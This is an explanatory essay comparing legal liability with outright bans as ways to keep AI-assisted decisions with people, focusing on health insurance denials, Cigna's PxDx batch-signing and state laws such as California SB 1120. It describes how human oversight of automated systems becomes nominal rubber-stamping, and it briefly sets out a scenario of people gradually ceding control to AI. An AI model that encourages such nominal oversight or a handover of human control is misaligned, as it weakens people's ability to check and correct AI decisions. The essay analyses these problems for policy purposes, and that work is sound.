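# Keeping Decisions Human: Legal Liability Compared with Outright Bans on Delegation to AI

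## Two ways of keeping a decision with a person

Insurers, hospitals, lenders and armies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that people used to make unaided. Lawmakers who want people to keep making those decisions have two main options. They can hold a named person accountable for the outcome, whatever tools that person used, or they can forbid anyone to delegate the decision to AI. The two often appear in the same statute, but they work differently, as a refused health insurance claim shows.

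A doctor asks a patient's insurer to pay for a scan. The insurer checks whether the scan is medically necessary, a step the industry calls utilization review, and refuses. Such refusals are common and usually final. Josh Becker, the California state senator who wrote a law on the subject, said that insurers across the United States denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025).

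Suppose an AI tool processed the file and recommended the refusal. If the law relies on a named person, a physician at the insurer signs the refusal and answers for it. The physician is responsible whether they spent an hour on the file or two seconds, and lawmakers hope that the prospect of punishment makes them review the file carefully. Under a ban, the tool's output cannot become a refusal, even if the tool errs less often than the physicians do. An insurer that lets the tool decide breaks the law even when the refusal was medically correct.

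California has used both liability and a ban. A California Assembly analysis describes the older rule, under which a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues could approve, change, delay or deny a request. Willfully violating the act that licenses health plans was already a crime, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 1120* (2025). SB 1120 then added a rule that an AI or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity, according to guidance in the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025).

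A *named responsible person* is an individual the law holds accountable for a decision, whether or not an AI produced it. A *ban on delegation* is a rule that forbids an AI system from making a given decision, regardless of how good its results are.

### Deciding on paper and deciding in fact

Under either kind of rule, a physician may sign the letter without having decided much. *Formal authority* is the legal right to decide, while *actual authority* belongs to the person or system whose judgment settles the outcome. A physician who approves the tool's refusals without examining the cases, a practice usually called *rubber-stamping*, keeps formal authority but gives up actual authority. A physician who does read the file may still defer to the tool because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers have measured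 in medicine and other fields.

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) uses a grid to describe this gap. One axis records whether a person has meaningful influence over the particular case, up to the power to override the machine. The other records whether a person appears to have that influence. The paper uses the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where a person seems to decide but a machine has full control, as when a physician signs a file without reading it. The harm it describes goes beyond wrong decisions. The patient does not know what there is to contest, and voters who cannot see that such decisions have been automated cannot judge whether they want them to be.

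The requirements for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggest what a person needs to have actual authority. Anyone who oversees an AI system needs enough understanding to recognize when to step in and enough control to do it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warned that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

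### Four legal tools

Four tools recur in the cases ahead. Three put pressure on an individual, but product liability targets the maker of the machine, so it can work against the others.

*Malpractice* is harm that a professional causes by falling below the *standard of care*, the conduct that courts expect of a competent member of the profession. A patient who sues must prove both the lapse and the harm. According to *Humans in the Loop*, by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), a physician who accepts an algorithm's wrong diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the developer, though the law is unsettled. Damages deter only people who can pay them, and lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay *judgment-proof*.

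*Professional licensing* reserves an act to people who hold a license, which a state board can take away. For example, only certain professionals may write a prescription, so when software recommends a drug, one of them must still prescribe it. Licensing combines the two approaches because it makes a named person responsible and also bars machines from the final act, often under rules that legislators wrote before anyone had such machines in mind.

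*Product liability* makes a manufacturer or seller answer for harm from a defective product, and strict liability does so regardless of fault. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin objects that strict liability burdens innovation by holding developers liable for risks that nobody could foresee, and that it suits AI poorly because the product changes after sale. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin prefers to presume the developer negligent unless it can show that it followed a recognized safety standard. The European Union's Product Liability Directive already requires courts to presume that an AI system caused the harm when its complexity would make this excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

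*Penalties on whoever signs a document* do not require an injured party. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for its contents, so a judge who finds invented cases in it can fine the lawyer without asking which program produced them. The signature makes the responsible person easy to find, but it is poor evidence that they read the document.

### How much a ban forbids

The strictest rule keeps AI out entirely. The insurer's physician works from the patient's records and may not use AI even to summarize them. This rule is simple to write but probably hard to enforce, since the physician can consult a chatbot on a phone.

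A support-only rule lets the tool sort files, summarize them and recommend an answer, but requires a person to make the decision. California's rule for insurers is an example.

A *sole-basis ban* is weaker still. AI may contribute nearly all of a decision but may not be its only basis. The best-known example is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions with significant effects that rest "solely" on automated processing. As Crootof and colleagues recount, some scholars read "solely" literally, so that a company can avoid the rule by adding even a nominal human. Official guidance instead requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Crootof and colleagues also describe a gap identified by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale. The rule applies only to the last step, so a program that filters or scores people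 earlier can shape the result without being covered.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think most AI systems in use probably fall outside the GDPR's protections for automated decisions, because a person takes part at some stage. Their title, *Humanwashing*, is a play on greenwashing. A company advertises its "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in an automated decision, and customers relax without learning what that person does.

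### The pull toward automation

An insurer that pays physicians to read every file has higher costs than one that does not. This is an example of *competitive pressure*, the loss of money, customers or military advantage faced by those who keep people making decisions while rivals automate.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case, arguing that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states through many small, individually sensible steps, without any AI seizing power. In business, AI systems would come to make better and faster decisions about investment, suppliers and the use of resources. Firms that ceded control to them would gain, and firms that insisted on strict human oversight would fall behind, perhaps until they could not compete at all. Firms also have reason to automate because software is cheap to copy, human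 experts take years to train, and employing people brings taxes and labor rules that have few counterparts for machines. Firms that expect to automate invest less in training people, which leaves fewer people able to check the machines.

The part of the argument most relevant to law is that firms profiting from automation would spend some of the money on influencing governments and public opinion. A statute that binds every insurer in a state removes much of the ordinary competitive pressure, since none of them loses customers to the others by obeying it. But it gives them a shared reason to want it repealed, and it does not remove pressure from competitors it doesn't cover.

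All this is a forecast based on incentives. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume, openly or tacitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well since Kulveit and colleagues wrote. It is less certain that capable AI will lead firms to hand over control, because law can prevent this, at least for a time.

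In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over handing decisions to AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke against a handover, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills presented Anthropic as favoring one, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied this and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

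Algorithms already complete the vast majority of stock trades, acting on opportunities within millionths of a second. A firm that required a person to approve each trade would perform far worse. Crootof and colleagues note that American regulators could have required human approval of every trade, and treat the absence of such a rule as a policy choice.

### Law already moves people in and out of decisions

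Crootof and colleagues show that the law has been placing people in automated decisions, and removing them, for years, often by accident. Debates about AI often overlook this and proceed as if the law had yet to address the subject.

Some laws require a person to be involved. The scholar Ben Green counted more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. More often, the law gives designers a reason to include a person without requiring it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a US statute of 2016, software that advises a clinician generally escapes review as a medical device if the clinician can check the basis of its advice. Duke University's team worked with regulators to make sure that Sepsis Watch, its warning system for a dangerous reaction to infection, qualified for this exemption. Liability has a similar effect, because as long as courts blame the person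 on the spot, designers have a reason to put someone there but no reason to make sure that person can affect anything.

The law also pushes people out of decisions. The National Security Agency reportedly kept people from viewing surveillance material on the theory that no "search" takes place if only a machine examines it. Malpractice law could do the same in medicine. Crootof and colleagues cite Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, who argued in 2019 that once an algorithm is good enough, following it will become the standard of care, and physicians who depart from it will be liable. Physicians would still be present but would have less and less to do. Liability can therefore give people a reason to defer to algorithms, even though it looks like a way to keep people in charge.

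Their other main claim is that legislatures can make a mistake when they add a person to an automated system. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers have drawn up since 1951. Lawmakers see that machines are fast and consistent and that people are flexible, and assume that a combination will have all these virtues. It may instead be as slow as a person and as rigid as a machine. Pilots and operators lose skills they no longer practice. People tire of watching a system that is nearly always right, and then have to take over when it fails.

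Human review can reduce mistakes when the software is bad. Michigan once let software called MIDAS accuse people of unemployment fraud with no human involvement, and an audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Where a person reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, which is a large improvement but still a dreadful rate. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and co-authors, in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination lost performance where the AI was stronger than the people and gained where it was not. If this pattern holds, requiring a person will reduce accuracy and add to wage costs once the AI is the better decider, and the rule will need a justification other than fewer mistakes.

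Crootof and colleagues list other reasons for keeping a person in a decision. A person can give reasons, show respect to the person affected, slow the process down, or answer for the result. They take no side on whether machines should decide. They advise lawmakers to choose which of these jobs the person has and then regulate the whole arrangement, including training, screens and staffing, as governments already do for railroads and nuclear reactors.

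### The moral crumple zone

Making a named person answer for the result is open to a particular abuse. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in automated systems, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had left a recurring blockage unresolved and had pushed workers to cut corners on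 valve tests. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

The operators did make the mistakes, and Elish does not deny it. But blaming only them is unfair, and it may also do little to fix the system they were using, as a Navy case described by Crootof and colleagues suggests. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual without knowing that this removed safeguards. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system across its destroyers.

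None of this makes it wrong to hold individuals responsible. Crootof and colleagues accept that doing so can be legitimate when the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The insurer's physician with two seconds per file has the power and possibly the judgment, but not the time.

### Three questions for every case

Was a person present? Signatures, licenses and staffing records usually settle this, and it is the easiest test for a company to pass.

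The useful evidence of whether a reviewer examined the matter is how long they took on each case, how often they overruled the machine, and whether they could have explained the decision without it.

A rule that keeps a decision with a person is tested when rivals become able to automate that decision. A rule that nobody had a reason to break has not faced this test. Under real pressure, a rule can fail visibly by being repealed, or less visibly by staying on the books while physicians sign refusals they have not read.

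## What liability and bans cost a firm that automates

A hypothetical firm, with figures invented for illustration, decides 100,000 insurance claims a year. An AI system drafts each decision and a trained employee checks it. Each check takes six minutes and forty seconds and costs $20 at $180 an hour, for a total of $2 million a year. The firm gets 1.0% of cases wrong with the check and would get 1.2% wrong without it. Each error does $5,000 of harm to a customer.

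The check therefore prevents 200 errors and $1 million of harm a year. Even if the firm had to pay in full for every error, dropping the check would save $2 million and add only $1 million in damages. Real firms pay for far fewer of their errors, because many victims never learn that a decision was wrong, and others won't sue over $5,000. If one error in twenty leads to payment, dropping the check adds $50,000 in damages.

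| Arrangement | Yearly cost of checking | Errors | Total cost if the firm pays for every error | Total cost if it pays for one in twenty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real check | $2,000,000 | 1,000 | $7,000,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Two-second signature that catches nothing | $10,000 | 1,200 | $6,010,000 | $310,000 |
| No person | $0 | 1,200 | $6,000,000 | $300,000 |

Liability alone does not give this firm enough financial reason to keep the employee. It would if each error caused more than $10,000 of harm and every victim collected damages, or if each error caused more than $200,000 of harm and one victim in twenty collected. A court could multiply damages by twenty to make up for the victims who never sue. Dropping the check would then cost the firm $1 million, the same as if every victim collected, but that is still less than the firm would save.

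Liability makes a firm weigh harm against the cost of preventing it. An economist might see nothing wrong here, since the firm was spending $2 million to prevent $1 million of harm. But liability doesn't account for other reasons to want a person involved, such as giving the customer an explanation.

Now suppose the AI does better alone because the employee overrules good drafts more often than bad ones, and the error rate without the check is 0.8%. The check now costs $2 million and causes 200 extra errors. If the firm pays for every error, keeping the employee costs it another $1 million in damages, and raising damages gives it more reason to remove the employee. As AI systems improve, this will probably be true of more decisions.

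### What a ban costs to obey

Suppose instead that the law bans the AI from deciding and fines the firm $10,000 for each case in which it does. Breaking the rule saves $20 a case. Leaving damages aside, the expected fine exceeds that saving once the regulator punishes more than 0.2% of breaches, or 200 cases a year. A regulator could reach that rate by auditing a few hundred files at random, without waiting for a customer to complain. The AI's error rate doesn't affect this calculation, so the ban keeps the employee even where liability would lead the firm to remove them. In the version where the AI does better alone, customers face 200 extra errors a year as a result.

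The cost of a ban depends on what the regulator counts as a human decision. If a signature is enough, the firm can pay someone to spend two seconds on each case, at $0.10 a case or $10,000 a year, the same as a single fine. One person could sign all 100,000 decisions in about 56 hours, while properly checking them would take about 11,000 hours, the work of more than five full-time employees. Doctors at some American health insurers have signed refusals in batches in much this way. A ban that accepts signatures as proof costs the firm almost nothing and barely changes who makes the decisions.

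A rule can remove most of a firm's financial motive for rubber-stamping by setting a minimum time per case or limiting how many cases one reviewer may handle in a day. If the minimum is seven minutes, a reviewer can still leave a file open that long without reading it, but the firm has already paid for the time and gains little from the inattention. Automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine's output, would remain.

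### Charging for an act or forbidding it

Legal scholars have long distinguished two ways of protecting something a person is entitled to. Under a liability rule, someone else may take or destroy it by paying a value that the state sets, even if the owner would have asked for more. The law can also make an entitlement inalienable, which means that the owner may not sell it. A strict ban on delegation resembles inalienability, because it would forbid customers of the invented firm from accepting machine decisions in exchange for a discount, even if they were glad to do so.

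*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) makes a related distinction between a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, and a sanction, which punishes them for doing something it forbids. According to a summary by Living Economics, an economics website, prices work especially well when the costs of complying differ a lot between people. Damages have this advantage, whereas a ban treats firms alike whatever their costs. If every victim collected, a competitor that spent $5 a case on its check would keep it, because it would prevent $10 of liability, and the invented firm would drop its $20 check.

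The 0.2% calculation above assumes that the firm treats a sanction as a price, multiplying the penalty by the chance of being caught. Some people do this, but most obey a reasonable rule backed by a reasonable penalty, and the sudden jump in cost at the edge of what is forbidden encourages them to. Where the legislature draws the line may therefore matter more than the size of the fine. A ban that accepts signatures puts the jump between no signature and a two-second one, so a law-abiding manager at the invented firm can comply in good conscience for $10,000 a year.

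*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that decide between liability after the harm and regulation beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether they are likely to escape suit, and what each system costs to run. It concludes that liability is suited to ordinary accidents and that the law should directly constrain serious hazards to health and the environment.

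These considerations conflict for the invented firm. Customers seldom sue, which favors regulation. But the firm knows that its check costs $20 and prevents $10 of harm, and a regulator writing one rule for a whole industry probably does not, which favors liability. Courts also cost money only when someone sues, while a regulator has to inspect files all year. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that either method can be better than the other and that using them together is generally better than using one alone, because each partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. California's rules for health insurers use both.

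### When the person who signs cannot pay

All these sums hold only if whoever owes the money has it. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000 (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*).

In Shavell's model, a person spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident causes a loss of *L*, the best level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. A risk-neutral person whose assets *y* are less than *L* minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, and so takes too little care, or none if *y* is low enough. Such people also take up dangerous activities too readily. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

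The problem is milder when the law requires only reasonable care. Under that rule a careful person owes nothing, so even someone who could not pay the full damages may find it worthwhile to take care. But a court can apply the rule only if it can tell whether the person took care.

Suppose the law makes the invented firm's employee personally liable, and the employee has $200,000. If one error in twenty leads to a claim, the year's claims come to about $250,000 with real checking and $300,000 with two-second signatures. The employee loses the full $200,000 either way, so damages alone give the employee no reason to read the files. The threat of losing a job or a license still would, because it does not depend on having savings.

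Insurance does not reliably solve this. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that they would never have had to pay for themselves, so they may sensibly go without. When people do insure, the effect on their care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can verify safety equipment can charge less to those who install it. But if an insurer cannot tell how well a utility trains its nuclear operators, the utility has less reason to train them. An insurer of the invented firm could ask for the log of review times but could not see whether the reviewers were paying attention.

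Governments can require people to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance before they take up a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can improve care but may shut out people with little money whose work would have been worthwhile. When insurers cannot observe care, compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care, just as voluntary insurance does.

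A simpler answer is to make the firm liable. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, points out that a victim can usually identify the firm more easily than the employee who worked with the AI, and that the firm usually has more money. Writing mainly about German law, Mayrhofer argues that a firm that combines people and AI has a duty to organize the combination well. For example, it could have employees write down their own view before they see the system's output, or train them in how the system produces that output.

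Mayrhofer would limit the duty to reasonable measures and starts from the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The check costs the invented firm $20 a case and lowers the probability of a $5,000 harm by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $10. By that test the firm may drop the check without being negligent, and it would owe nothing for the 200 extra errors because this kind of liability depends on fault. Mayrhofer adds that a human check does little good where the person and the AI judge in similar ways, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

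Having a person in the process can also make it harder for the victim to win. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in some AI cases, but a recital excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only given advice. Mayrhofer agrees with critics that this exclusion misjudged the victim's difficulty, which is proving that somebody inside an unfamiliar organization fell short. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

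### Moving the liability to the developer

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024), an American law professor, argues that companies building AI can use the person who supervises it as a shield against liability. Defendants in product cases have long blamed the user's mistake, and a user whose job is to catch the machine's errors is easy to blame. Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe and to pass responsibility to their customers. Both practices help to create what Elish called a moral crumple zone. Tschider proposes a statute that would place duties of design, testing and review on the people who create the system and let victims enforce those duties in court.

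Making developers liable may not keep people making the decisions. Recent economic models suggest that liability improves the AI but often weakens the human check on it.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a surgeon or lawyer, who chooses between a safe course and a risky one that pays more but may harm a client. An AI system advises whether the risky course is likely to turn out well. Sometimes the advice is a hallucination, a confident answer with no sound basis, which in the model is no more reliable than a coin toss. The expert can pay to verify the advice, which catches some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but nobody outside the company can observe how much it spends.

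If the expert is liable for the harm, the expert checks the AI's advice whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because buyers cannot see the improvement and so will not pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert makes worse decisions about checking. An expert who cares little about reputation follows favorable advice without checking it. One who cares more may check too little, check too much, or avoid a risk worth taking, depending on the circumstances. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that expert liability can be better overall only when it leads experts to check, and that developer liability is always better once the technology is accurate enough.

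In their numerical illustration, the risky course has a payoff of 4 and a 30% chance of causing 20 in harm, and a bad outcome also damages the expert's reputation by 4. Verification has a cost of 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Their formulas then imply that a fully liable expert verifies favorable advice when the AI's signal is correct between about 57% and 95% of the time. Above 95%, the expert acts on the advice without checking it, which the model counts as efficient. Even liability that works perfectly therefore stops keeping a person in the decision once the AI is accurate enough.

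De Chiara and colleagues also considered a rule under which the developer pays if the expert verified the advice, and the expert pays otherwise. Experts check more than is worthwhile under this rule. If a court can confirm that the expert ran a check but not what it found, the rule can also lead to something close to rubber-stamping. An expert with little reputation at stake may run the check, discover that the advice was a hallucination, and take the risky course anyway, because the developer will pay.

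The model's conclusions depend on the assumptions that buyers cannot observe the system's accuracy and that experts know roughly how good it is. If buyers could observe accuracy, expert liability would produce the right investment as well as the right amount of checking, so public testing of AI systems could strengthen the case for holding the user liable.

Marie Obidzinski and Yves Oytana, economists in France, dropped this last assumption in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (2022). In their model, the AI predicts a fact, such as whether a patient has cancer, and the user has to work out what to do about it, such as whether this patient would benefit from aggressive treatment. A user who judges the AI's accuracy correctly should bear all the liability. A user who overrates the AI will pay too much for a poor system, and the maker takes advantage by investing too little in quality.

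Putting all the liability on the maker fails for a different reason. The user then has no incentive to think about the patient's case and stops doing so. Obidzinski and Oytana found that splitting the liability works better if the user's share is large enough to keep them thinking. A rule that makes the maker liable only if the system falls below a set quality standard is generally better still.

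Obidzinski and Oytana's later model, in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (2025), shows that a maker whose customers overrate its system may invest either too much or too little in accuracy. Under some conditions, making the maker bear a larger share of the liability leads the user to think harder. They also explain that a negligence rule cannot require users to think carefully, because nobody else can observe mental effort. A court can establish that a doctor ordered a second scan, but not how carefully the doctor weighed the result.

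### What an outsider can see

The same difficulty arises under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. This obligation was postponed and will apply from December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions on credit and hiring. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the output doesn't show whether a reviewer was able to override it, because a file that a competent reviewer approved looks the same as one that nobody read. The ability also weakens when the system is good. A regulator can confirm that the company assigned and trained someone, but Bauer considers this poor evidence that the person can override the system. In a trial that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5%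 of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, thinks that a company can prove its reviewers are competent only by promising to pay if they fail. The payment has to be large enough to make up for the failures that clients can't prove. If the invented firm's customers could prove one error in twenty, it would have to promise $100,000 for each proven $5,000 loss. The firm must also have the money, and courts must be willing to enforce a payment so much larger than the loss. English courts may do so where a clause protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as one.

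An outsider can probably learn more than Bauer claims. Airport security services test their X-ray screeners by inserting false images of weapons among the bag scans. A regulator could similarly plant faulty AI recommendations among a reviewer's cases and count how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who signs off after two seconds would fail this test, and it would cost far less than rechecking every decision.

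Insurance has meanwhile become harder to rely on, as exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. In Bauer's model, such a withdrawal of coverage shrinks the promises that companies can credibly make. If the withdrawal is deep and lasts long enough, courts no longer see large promises protecting anything in the market. They go back to enforcing only ordinary compensation and continue to do so even after coverage returns. Bauer calibrated the model rather than estimating it from data, so this is only a possible outcome.

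Shavell's analysis suggests a more immediate effect, which depends on the company's wealth. A rich company that loses its insurance cover has to pay for its own errors again, which gives it more reason to check for them, especially if its insurer could never observe the checking. A company with few assets has little to lose, and its victims no longer have an insurer who might have paid them. The wording of the exclusions could also matter. If a policy excluded decisions made by a machine but covered those made by a person with a machine's help, the invented firm would have a new reason to buy the $0.10 signature.

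## Health insurance denials: the doctor's signature and the laws that followed

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, built a real version of the two-second signature. In the fall of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary. The denial letter was signed by one of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors an insurer employs to review claims. The news organization ProPublica, which investigated with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that this director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

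### How PxDx produced a refusal

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whose group had built something similar at UnitedHealthcare, developed it after Cigna brought him in around 2010 to look for savings. His team listed tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. Software checked the procedure and diagnosis on each claim against this list. Cigna could pay matching claims automatically, and the software marked the rest for refusal and sent them to a medical director, who signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

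Under the ordinary process, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director then reviewed it. Former executives said refusing a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Many routine tests cost no more than that, so Cigna paid for them. PxDx made refusing such claims cheap enough to be worthwhile. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying every claim for this test without review. Its staff estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

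Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, the same rate assumed for the invented firm. If patients appealed refusals of the nerve test at that rate and won every appeal, Cigna would give back about $120,000 of its $2.4 million.

Internal Cigna records that ProPublica saw showed that the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. Even a quick three-minute review of each claim would have taken 15,000 hours, the full working time of more than 40 doctors for two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At three minutes each, those would have taken 6,050 hours, but the two months contain only 1,416. Cigna could see how fast its doctors worked, because it sent them a monthly scorecard.

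A short review might still have been worth its cost to Cigna. If a doctor's time cost $200 an hour, a three-minute review would cost $10, while refusing a nerve test saved $135. But doctors who looked at the files would presumably have approved some of the claims, and Cigna would have had to pay for those tests.

Cigna disputes most of this account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and cannot deny anyone care, because the reviews happen after treatment. Cigna has described PxDx as a simple sorting process that does not use AI, and in its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that it is an "algorithm." Its lawyers argued in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information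 before approving a refusal, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, doubted that its purpose was to speed up approvals, since Cigna had been paying these claims before.

Cigna is probably right that PxDx is not AI in the usual sense, because checking a claim against a list requires no machine learning. The distinction matters because some of the laws that followed apply only to AI.

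### The lawsuit

California's older rule allowed only physicians and other competent professionals to make these refusals, so it already ruled out refusals by software without mentioning software. The state's regulator could fine a health plan for each violation. In July 2023 patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, relying on this rule and on their insurance plans, which promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

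Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide, since they approved each refusal. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that Cigna's reading of the promise, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button," conflicted with the plain language of the plans. On the state-law duty, he reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. A judge must assume at this stage that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

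If Drozd's reading is correct, a bare signature was already unlawful in California before anyone drafted a law on AI. Patients had trouble using the older rule because they had to find out how the insurer made its decision and then show what they had lost.

Six patients brought the case. Cigna produced evidence that it sends a separate letter with every PxDx refusal and that three of the six had never received one, so those three could not challenge the system. A fourth, Randall Rentsch, received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but said he learned only from the 2023 article that Cigna was using it to review claims. Drozd also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits, because none had identified a term in their plan that entitled them to the care. The surviving claims concern Cigna's process. The patients want the money Cigna gained from it, but the remedy Drozd clearly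 accepted was an order to change how Cigna handles claims.

By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs apply on October 29, 2026, to represent everyone whose claims Cigna refused in this way. The court had earlier set a trial for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the patients sued. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses.

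### Would 1.2 seconds satisfy the new laws?

The ProPublica report and a lawsuit against UnitedHealth prompted states to write rules specifically about software. California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws later that year. Washington, Iowa, Georgia and Utah followed in 2026. The first five laws differ in what they forbid the software to do and what they require of the doctor.

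| Law | Central rule | Does it cover a simple matching list like PxDx? | Would a 1.2-second signature satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1120 | Software may not refuse, delay or change care, and the reviewer must consider the patient's history | Yes | No |
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make a refusal, "wholly or partly" | Probably | Probably not, unless the software counts as administrative support |
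| Nebraska LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis of a refusal | Doubtful | Possibly |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must review each refusal and use independent medical judgment | Yes, whatever the tool | No |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software may not replace the judgment of health care providers | Yes | Probably not |

California's law is the most explicit about what the reviewer must do. Under *California SB 1120* (2024), as archived in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, a physician or other competent professional must make the decision by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. The software must also base its output on the patient's circumstances, which a list of matching codes does not do. The rules cover any "algorithm, or other software tool,"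 so Cigna could not avoid them by showing that PxDx is not AI. They also apply to reviews after treatment, which is when PxDx operates.

In California, a plan's letter refusing care must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A doctor who refuses 121,000 claims in two months would struggle to answer calls about them, but the law sets no minimum time per case and no limit on cases per reviewer.

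The Texas Legislature considered three degrees of ban in one bill, *S.B. No. 815* (2025). The first version, filed in January, only barred AI from being the sole basis of a denial. In March a Senate committee replaced it with a nearly complete ban, under which software could not "suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. The committee's version also required that any denial of care ordered by a physician be made by another physician in the same or a similar specialty. The legislature settled on a rule that an automated system may not "make, wholly or partly," a denial, and dropped the physician requirement. The Senate passed the bill 30–0 and the House 116–13.

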